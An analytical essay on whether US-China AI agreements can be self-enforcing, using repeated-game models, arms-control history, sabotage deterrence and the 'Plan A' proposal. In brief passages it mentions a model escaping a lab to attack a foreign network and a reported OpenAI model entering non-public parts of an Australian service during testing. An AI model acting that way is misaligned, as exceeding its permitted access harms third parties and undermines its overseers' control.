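No court can punish a state that breaks an agreement on AI. Realists conclude that the agreement must be self-enforcing, meaning that at every stage each state expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. This requires that a state that cheats be caught in time and lose something it values.

### When patience is enough

States A and B can punish each other if they face the same choice repeatedly. In the repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma with risks of 5% and 10%, each state receives the payoffs every period instead of once. Both start by holding back, but if either catches the other racing, it races from then on. The threat is believable because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

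A earns 6 in each period if it complies. If it cheats, it earns 8.5 until B finds out and 2.5 in each period afterwards. Let δ be the value A places on the next period as a share of the present one, and n the number of periods B takes to find out. A has no reason to cheat if

δ^n ≥ (8.5 − 6) / (8.5 − 2.5)

The right-hand side is about 0.42. If B finds out after one period, A must value the next period at 42% or more of the present one. If B needs four periods to find out, the figure rises to about 80%.

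Most governments are probably patient enough to pass this test. One that valued each year at 90% of the year before would comply even if its rival needed eight years to discover cheating. It would cheat if discovery took 14 years, which is how long Moscow's cheating went undiscovered after it ratified the ban on biological weapons. The test assumes that B would respond to cheating by racing permanently. But a mutual race gives B only 2.5, so B may prefer to forgive, and a government that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

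The calculation fails if a single undetected lead would be decisive, because B punishes A by racing, and racing no longer hurts A once A dominates. Suppose A values each year at 90% of the year before, and each year of undetected cheating gives A some chance of a decisive strategic advantage, after which it earns 8.5 a year permanently.

| Chance of a decisive lead in each undetected year | Longest delay in detection that still deters A |
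|---|---|
| 0% | About 8 years |
| 10% | About 4 years |
| 30% | Just under 2 years |
| 50% | About 1 year |

Above 54%, even detection after one year comes too late. If the first undetected lead is certain to be decisive, patience doesn't help, because A is choosing between 8.5 forever and 6 forever.

Most proposals for AI agreements try to change one part of this calculation. The entries below are judgements.

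| Design | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bans on uses neither side wants | The temptation to cheat | The race in everything else |
| Small reciprocal steps | The high cost of trusting wrongly | The temptation once restraint is complete |
| Incident channels | Collapse through accident or false alarm | Deliberate cheating |
| Limits tied to inspection | Slow detection | A lead that becomes decisive before anyone can respond |
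| Sharing benefits or knowledge with the laggard | The laggard's reason to race | The leader's reason to stop sharing once it is far ahead |
| Threats to disable a rival's project | Punishment that comes too late | Escalation, and doubt that anyone would carry out the threat |

### Agreements that ask little, and one that asked a lot

The easiest agreement to keep is a ban on something neither side wants to do, as the Shenzhen promise on military decisions may be.

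Making an agreement smaller doesn't by itself make it more stable. If everything at stake shrinks to a tenth, the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment shrink together, and A still has to value the next period at least 42% as much as the present one to keep the agreement. Negotiators who want an agreement to last have to choose a subject on which the gain from cheating is small relative to the loss from punishment.

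In a 1996 article, *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may keep most of their treaties because the treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. The high rate of compliance would then be weak evidence for the view, held by some scholars, that enforcement matters little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States usually gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger punishment.

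An analyst can apply this by finding out what each government planned before it signed. If neither side had intended to hand military decisions to machines, years of perfect compliance with the Shenzhen promise would be almost no evidence that the two could keep a limit on training.

The INF Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can also keep a demanding agreement for a long time. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could inspect the other for 13 years. Both had recently spent heavily on these weapons, so neither would have scrapped them without a deal.

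Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington. The American missiles in Europe could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet ones threatened America's allies and could not reach most of the United States. Removing each American missile was therefore valuable enough to Moscow that it could accept unequal cuts and still guard its relative power.

The treaty also easily passed the repeated-game test. Each superpower still had thousands of nuclear weapons on submarines, bombers and long-range missiles, so a hidden stock of medium-range missiles would not have let either dominate the other. The victim of cheating could have built new missiles and would have been worse off only briefly. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

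Downs and his colleagues argued that deep agreements are possible but need enforcement, and the INF Treaty had ample enforcement. The treaty is an encouraging precedent for AI if a country could make up the lead its rival gained during a period of cheating, but much less so if that lead would be decisive.

### Small steps and open lines

When trust is low, two states can begin with steps so small that neither risks much. In the running example, a state that trusts wrongly loses 3.5. If the first step is a tenth as large, it loses only about 0.35. Each side can wait to see whether the other follows before it takes the next step.

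In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from its ships. Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. The exchange took days rather than the years a treaty would have needed, but it included no inspections, and American officials later said that Russia had not kept all its promises.

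Building an agreement in small steps doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. The early steps are easy to keep mainly because a state that cheats on them would forfeit the larger benefits still to come. Once both states have taken all the steps, that incentive is gone, and the finished agreement has to pass the same test as one signed all at once.

An agreement can also collapse when nobody has cheated. A model might escape from a laboratory and attack a foreign network, and the victim might mistake this for a deliberate breach. Suppose there is a 20% chance in each period that such a false alarm will send both states back to racing, and that B needs four periods to detect real cheating. Even a perfectly patient A would do slightly better by cheating, because the agreement is too likely to end before the benefits of restraint outweigh the gains from cheating. If a channel for explaining incidents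 cuts the chance of a false alarm to 5%, A does better by complying as long as it values the next period at least 85% as much as the present one.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar channel for their navies, whose ships and aircraft had been harassing each other dangerously. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for encounters and had officers from both sides meet regularly to review complaints. It did not limit the size of either fleet. Such a channel can protect other agreements, but it cannot reassure a state that suspects its rival of lying about an incident.

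Inspection reduces how long a state can expect to keep a lead it gains by cheating, so states should agree on a limit and its inspection terms together. A state that accepts the limit now and leaves inspection for later gives its rival an opportunity to cheat.

### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

A lagging state has the most reason to reject a pause, so the leader can offer it something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, works out when both sides would keep such a bargain without outside enforcement. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert it to weapons.

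In their model, each of two states decides in every period whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states. A state reaches "transformative AI" after some number of discoveries that nobody knows in advance. The first to get there gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks these terms, both go back to competing. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, while the laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for the research. Both also suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting.

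Whether the bargain holds depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead:

- With a gap of one, the laggard breaks the deal, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader breaks it, because it would probably win a race anyway.

The range is narrow when ordinary advances in AI are moderately valuable and the stakes of coming first are high, but other assumptions allow a wider one. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race without any bargain. No gap is large or small enough to sustain an agreement if those advances are worth too much.

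Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to keep. In the example, a state that loses the race suffers a loss of 4 in every later period. If the loss were only 1, then whatever the gap between the two states, the laggard would accept the bargain but the leader would refuse, because the leader shares its discoveries only out of fear of losing.

This also explains why simply paying the laggard can fail. If the leader pays in money, its technical lead keeps growing, and a race frightens it less each year. At some point it could stop paying without consequence. The laggard can see that day coming and would start racing before it arrives. The leader can foresee that too, so it stops paying earlier still, and the deal unravels from the end back to the beginning. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain. (In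 some other cases, though, only payment works.)

Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive poor monitoring. The laggard may not bother with secret research even if the leader can't detect it, for instance when transformative AI is far off or failures are very costly. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule. But a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard will take this for cheating.

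In realist terms, the bargain should be more acceptable to the leader than a plan that closes the gap, because it preserves the leader's relative position. The laggard has more to worry about, since it agrees to let its rival reach transformative AI first. The model ends at that point and omits what a dominant state might do to a country whose help it no longer needs. In practice, governments also cannot count discoveries as the model does, so neither side could be sure whether the gap was two or three.

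Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build one within a decade, objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers of nuclear technology required countries to join a non-proliferation agreement before receiving help.

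The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, and points out that the United States also shared nuclear technology with countries that stayed outside it. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies suggesting that civilian assistance makes countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of those studies also found that joining the NPT makes countries less likely to start a weapons programme.

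The comparison is weaker still for two great powers. Many of the countries that gave up the bomb relied on a superpower to protect them, but China would have no protector against the United States. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports one argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. The earlier Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed partly because Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Sharing safety knowledge can raise similar suspicions. According to Hatz, a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China found that sharing such knowledge about complex technologies required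 close technical work and a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Preventive sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe, is a harsher way to hold a rival back. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would use covert means or cyberattacks first and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

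Such a threat can deter even a state that cares nothing about the future. If successful sabotage would immediately reduce a cheating state's payoff to the 2.5 of an open race, a 42% chance of success makes cheating worth less than the payoff of 6 from restraint. The threat can also deter a bid for a decisive lead, if the sabotage comes before the state gains that lead.

Mazarr's doubts about striking hundreds of targets, and Mueller's about small covert attacks, apply to this proposal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise several more. Sabotage would delay dangerous AI but not stop it, because researchers would keep finding better methods and making better chips until they no longer needed large data centres to advance. Security at the leading projects is also likely to improve, partly because AI can find and repair flaws in software. If cyberattacks and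 covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival had hidden a project there.

The deterrent also requires each rival to believe that the others regard very powerful AI as either extremely dangerous or decisive. Otherwise, it won't expect them to attack. States in this kind of stand-off might also train their AI systems to prevail over a powerful enemy, which could encourage the systems to seek power. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also criticize the deterrent in their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

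Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an uncontrolled race would also raise the risk of war, and they can't say whether the race or deterrence would raise it more. They argue that deterrence and cooperation "may complement each other". Deterrence would give researchers and governments more time before the most dangerous systems arrive, and cooperation would help them make more progress on safety each year. If deterrence doubled the time and cooperation doubled the yearly progress, the two together would produce four times as much progress. But they warn that deterrence could create so much hostility that cooperation became impossible, and they leave open whether states should pursue deterrence.

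The two policies can also interfere with each other in practice. A state may need secret access to a rival's data centre to be able to sabotage it, for example through a software flaw that only its own hackers know about. An inspection agreement gives both sides reason to search their systems thoroughly, and any secret access they find will look like preparation for an attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice between racing and restraint as a stag hunt. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, lower the value of racing because of its dangers, and then raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks. The second change assumes that the two states have already made cooperation work. It may accurately describe the position they could reach, but it can't explain how they would get there.

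A treaty could also include the threat of destruction. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. Violators could face penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of their infrastructure.

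### What a full agreement might look like

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* combines several of these designs. The group released it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group puts the chance that something like this will happen at 5% to 20%, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

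Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes the agreement as beginning with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would also trace existing chips through customer records, and the planners estimate that this could find 98.5% of those chips. The chips would then go to data centres that both sides can inspect.

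Companies would keep training better models, but only up to a limit that both countries raised together. The companies would have to publish their research methods, but not their models' weights. In the mid-2030s, progress would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and those systems would work on making superintelligence safe.

Kokotajlo thinks each side would have a selfish reason to accept. American officials might fear losing control of the technology, a war with China, or a company or president using AI to seize power at home. China might conclude it was going to lose the race and prefer an enforced tie. He doubts that Chinese leaders currently expect to lose. They probably believe their position will improve with time, and as long as they do, they have little reason to sign.

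The planners worked out a scenario in which the Chinese government cheats by hiding a project beneath a hydroelectric power station. They estimate that with only the 1.5% of chips left outside the agreement, the project would need more than a decade to bring about an explosive improvement in AI. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to do it in months, and so should be even more worried about having no agreement.

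Smuggling could undermine this arrangement, because if China doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove that it has declared them all, even if it wants to. Kokotajlo therefore recommends that Washington either enforce its export controls properly or drop them.

As in Gan's model, computing power would keep growing, so a resumed race would go much faster. To address this, the plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. Each side would also build its new data centres in a third country within the other's reach, such as Mongolia or Canada. If the agreement broke down, each could destroy the other's new computing power without bombing the rival's home territory. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM.

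Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a sympathetic critique, doubts that this would work. In the plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes an explosive improvement in AI about five times faster. An improvement that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed several days to detect a breach could be too late.

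Forethought's greatest worry is that the victim would choose not to respond. Suppose the United States cheats. China could destroy the American data centres, knowing that it would lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. The economic loss from destruction would be certain and enormous, especially since the plan also requires each side to be able to destroy the other's chip factories and robots. Destruction would also worsen China's relative position. Under the plan, the United States has less than twice as much computing power as China by 2040, but if the data centres were destroyed, the chips that each side keeps safely in storage would leave the United States with ten times as much.

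This is a serious flaw in an agreement meant to enforce itself. In the repeated game, B punishes cheating by racing, which is also B's best response once A is racing. Under Plan A, the victim would have to hurt itself to punish cheating, and in nuclear deterrence the same fear of retaliation stops a state from striking. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies, and the arrangement is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions.

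Forethought's other suggestion is to stop building chips and data centres first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Anyone who broke the agreement would then have less computing power to use. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does, and large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than smaller, more opaque ones. Forethought isn't sure which route is safer, but it leans towards limiting hardware first because governments could relax that limit later, whereas they would find it very hard to dismantle data centres that their economies had come to depend on.

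The plan also has a relative-gains problem. Kokotajlo calls publishing research methods a serious concession to China, and says the United States would lock in some advantage in computing power in exchange. Forethought notes that this advantage would be far smaller than today's, and fears that China would be much better placed to win if the agreement collapsed. Beijing might also object, because a treaty that fixed any American lead could remind it of the Baruch Plan. Kokotajlo leaves the exact terms to negotiators, but a realist would expect the agreement's success to depend on those terms.

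Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects more broadly that monitoring does not address the commitment problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for lacking decision-making procedures. The two governments would have to agree repeatedly on when to raise the ceiling, and a deadlock could end the agreement even if neither had cheated.

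Kokotajlo has since said that he would now have the United States regulate its own companies before it seeks a deal. For example, it could require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he estimates now take about half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He thinks it would also slow China, because Chinese developers rely so heavily on American ideas and models. The United States could take this step without a treaty and would keep most of its lead if he is right about China, but if he is wrong, it would give up part of that lead with no promise in return.

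## Testing the theory on the United States and China

Realism is easy to fit to events afterwards, so an analyst should decide what would count as evidence before looking at what the United States and China have done.

### What each answer would look like

Feigned cooperation requires a promise of restraint. A government that openly says it means to win, and keeps building, isn't feigning anything.

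| | Feigned cooperation | Open competition with limited cooperation | Sincere restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the government promises** | To hold back on something that affects relative power | To avoid accidents and misuse, while it competes | To hold back on something that affects relative power |
| **What it does** | Carries on in secret | Builds openly | Gives up a capability at a real cost |
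| **How it treats checks** | Prefers wording that nobody can test | Has promised little that needs checking | Accepts checks on what it promised, or proposes them |
| **What would rule this out** | It has made no promise of restraint | It breaks a promise in secret, or accepts a costly limit and keeps it | It expands the activity it promised to limit |

Both feigned cooperation and open competition are consistent with realism. Sincere restraint would count heavily against offensive realism, especially if the United States accepted a verifiable cap on AI training while it was still ahead. It would also count against defensive realism, unless inspection had improved or defence had become cheaper first.

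Open competition would be weak evidence for realism, because lobbying or an election could also produce it. Telling these explanations apart requires details, such as whether chip policy follows the balance of power or the interests of companies that sell chips.

The test for racing is the earlier one: whether a government sped up, or dropped a precaution, because of its rival.

### What the two governments have said

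In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI. They issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their accounts of the meeting.

The Lima statement was clear, but it required little change from either country. The United States had already committed itself to the same position in the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, and nothing public suggested that China planned to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such assurances. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating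 a launch, and they think automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground.

In July 2025 the United States and China published AI plans three days apart. The American plan was titled *Winning the Race*. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the US administration treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". In its plan for global AI governance, China called for common safety standards and help for poorer countries. It also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai.

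The United States' stated aim of winning and China's stated aim of cooperating partly reflect which country is ahead. A country that is behind gains from rules that restrain the leader and from sharing technology, so China would have had reason to publish a plan for cooperation whatever its intentions. It had also announced in 2017 that it aimed to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its cooperation with other countries has a competitive side too. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argued that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026.

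The current diplomacy began in Beijing in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the two governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

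The American and Chinese accounts of their agreement differ even on the name of the technology. The White House announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua's bulletin on the same agreement, *Urgent* (2026), calls it AI. The difference could matter because a dialogue on superintelligence might leave out the simpler systems that armed forces already use.

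On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reported that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, urged both countries at the same event to make cooperation the main theme and manage their disagreements.

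Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent described their understanding on military decisions in a television interview. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), doesn't mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control, and Trump asks for more cooperation on agriculture, energy and superintelligence.

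The two versions don't contradict each other, since human control of AI would include its military uses. But the two governments didn't publish the same specific promise, as they had after Lima. If a Chinese commander later let software decide when to attack, Beijing could say that its account of Shenzhen contained no such commitment. Washington could back away almost as easily from a cabinet member's remarks on television.

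Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He was therefore not pretending to favour restraint.

### What they have done

On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

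Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad, so they did not need to import them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. A rule that slowed Chinese developers in this way would fit what offensive realists expect of a leading state.

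The export controls still have a large exception, which lets China buy Nvidia's H200 under licence. The H200 is a powerful chip, though not the company's best. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that Chinese customers had placed few orders as the country tried to build its own supply, and that China was probably many years behind.

China can also apply pressure because it dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, which it then suspended as part of a trade truce. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the White House's summary of the May summit listed rare earths among its concerns, while China's main account left them out.

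The other economic dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

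Both governments have a point. Developers everywhere use distillation, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. It is harder to tell how much China's progress depends on distillation. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies help their rivals catch up each time they release a better model, and Washington has more reason to want the best models kept private.

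Both armed forces are also openly building autonomous weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, which officials said was meant to offset China's larger numbers. It aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 reported by DefenseScoop. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and it showed uncrewed aircraft and underwater drones at its military parade in September 2025.

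This record contains some evidence of racing. Replicator was an American effort to speed up because of China. In September 2026, according to The Straits Times, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That comes close to declining a precaution because of a rival. The clearest Chinese example is the drive to make its own chips, which American controls have given China a strong reason to speed up.

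But none of this breaks a promise, because neither government has said it would slow the training of better models, buy fewer drones or stop competing over chips. Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The distillation charge comes closest to covert racing, because the companies allegedly took something without permission. Even if the charge is true, they violated an American firm's terms of service, and China had made no promise of restraint that this would break.

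Public evidence suggests that both countries are competing openly and cooperating on a few shared dangers. This conclusion is more reliable for the United States, where officials, companies and journalists disclose a great deal, than for China, where a secret programme would be easier to hide. Such programmes can stay hidden for a long time, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

### What the new agreements are worth as evidence

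The Shenzhen understanding and the incident channel are the two most specific results of this year's diplomacy. The table applies the earlier tests to them, and its entries are judgements.

| | Understanding on military decisions | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of agreeing** | Almost none | Almost none |
| **Cost of keeping it** | Speed in battle, if it covers individual attacks | Secrecy and embarrassment, once there is an incident to report |
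| **What a rival can check** | Published doctrine and perhaps exercises, but not software | Whether a warning arrives before the rival learns of the incident by other means |
| **What remains undefined** | Which decisions count, and what a human has to do | Which incidents count, who answers, and what follows |

A 2012 Pentagon directive, which the Biden administration revised in 2023, already required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Both governments could therefore agree in Shenzhen without changing their stated policies.

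Each side learns very little about the other from an agreement with such minimal requirements. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A puts the chance that B is sincere at 40%. If every sincere state would agree to keep humans involved, and nine out of ten insincere ones would too, then B's agreement should raise A's estimate only to about 43%.

Bessent's wording also changed in ways that alter the promise. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the last version, a general could order an operation and let a swarm of drones choose every target. A human might also be "involved" by approving a machine's list of targets without time to read it.

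Armies have a practical reason to prefer the loose version. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs permission to fire is then useless. A strict promise would therefore put an army at a disadvantage in the kind of war that the United States and China might fight, over Taiwan for instance. Jamming is also one of the few ways to test compliance, because a drone that keeps picking targets after losing its link has no human deciding for it. But nobody can run that test on a rival's drones in peacetime.

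The incident channel is more likely to produce real evidence of sincerity. Setting it up proves nothing, but a government that used it to report an accident with its own country's model would reveal what had gone wrong and perhaps which systems were vulnerable. An insincere rival would rather keep quiet. If Beijing or Washington warned the other about an incident it had not yet noticed, that would be stronger evidence than the whole Shenzhen meeting.

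For that to happen, both sides need to know what to report. The United States and China have not publicly specified what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side might still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

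Vague thresholds also make silence hard to interpret. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of a serious incident in a given year. If its government would report nine in ten such incidents, there is a 9% chance that one occurred in a year without a warning. If the threshold is so unclear that the government would report only three in ten, that chance rises to 41%.

Another gap arises because companies usually discover an incident before their government does. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has said that during internal training and testing in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics. If the service had been Chinese, Washington could have warned Beijing only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and reported it in time. A channel between governments therefore needs domestic rules that require companies to report incidents.

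Comparing methods for testing models, which Bessent hoped to discuss, would be slightly riskier than a hotline because it would reveal how much each side knows. China's public summary of the September agreement didn't mention such comparisons. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, although distrust could hinder them.

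Realists can easily explain this kind of cooperation. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. They note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries were still competing over the weapons themselves at the time.

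### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are rivals in the same contest, as the discussion so far has assumed. They argue that China does not yet appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, and that neither country has adopted the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes in a 2026 book chapter that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

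American institutions have promoted the idea that AI is a race to be won. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

China's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025, by contrast, set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services, not for reaching superintelligence. The scarcity of H200 orders also suggests that the Chinese government expects a long contest and is putting its own industry first. If it thought a decisive advantage was a year or two off, it would want every good chip it could get, even a foreign one.

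The evidence that China isn't racing comes mostly from what it says in public, and a state racing in secret would say much the same. Suppose an analyst sees a 50% chance that Beijing is racing, and thinks that a government would stay silent about racing half the time if it were racing and always if it weren't. Official silence should then lower the estimate to 33%, which is still too high to rule out a secret race.

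China may also be holding back because it lacks the chips. Its developers were renting advanced ones abroad until the November rule, so their few orders for the H200 don't prove a lack of demand. China might race once its own chip factories catch up. Some Chinese companies already name superintelligence as their goal, as Alibaba's chief executive did in September 2025. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

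Race language also appears outside the United States. The commentators in Asia Times described a global AI race in which Beijing was pulling ahead. But they meant AI in general, and competing over exports and industrial uses carries different risks from competing to build a superintelligent system first.

Rendall and colleagues seem right that nobody has shown that China has a crash programme for superintelligence. This is awkward for offensive realism, because if such a system could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the fearful states Mearsheimer describes should already be racing to build it. A realist can answer that Beijing doesn't believe in that advantage, or thinks it is far off. Rendall and colleagues similarly write that policymakers in general are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

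That answer saves the theory but also makes it testable. If Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close and decisive, offensive realists would have to predict a rapid shift of chips, money and researchers into training the largest models. If that shift didn't follow, they could blame only a shortage of chips.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States has not raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. The November rule, which came after their paper, weakens this argument, although China can still buy the H200 chip.

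They also warn that if the race story takes hold, it could set off a security dilemma in which China feels compelled to race, making the story true.

Some people who take the danger seriously still favour racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment and get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that China might not wait quietly for the United States to finish, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would share its makers' aims. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails supports the second objection, which matters because a lead improves safety only if the government that has it is willing to slow down.

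### Companies, voters and divided governments

If Americans partly created the story of an AI race with China, some of them may profit from it. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in tough policies exaggerated foreign threats. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company could use that argument to push for lighter regulation.

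But companies have different interests. Nvidia earns money by selling chips to China, while developers of AI models may benefit when Chinese competitors can't get them. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. That decision is hard to explain by relative power alone. A state worried mainly about its rival's strength would not allow the sale of better chips to that rival for a share of the revenue, unless it thought the sales would keep the rival dependent on American technology, as some officials have argued about other chips.

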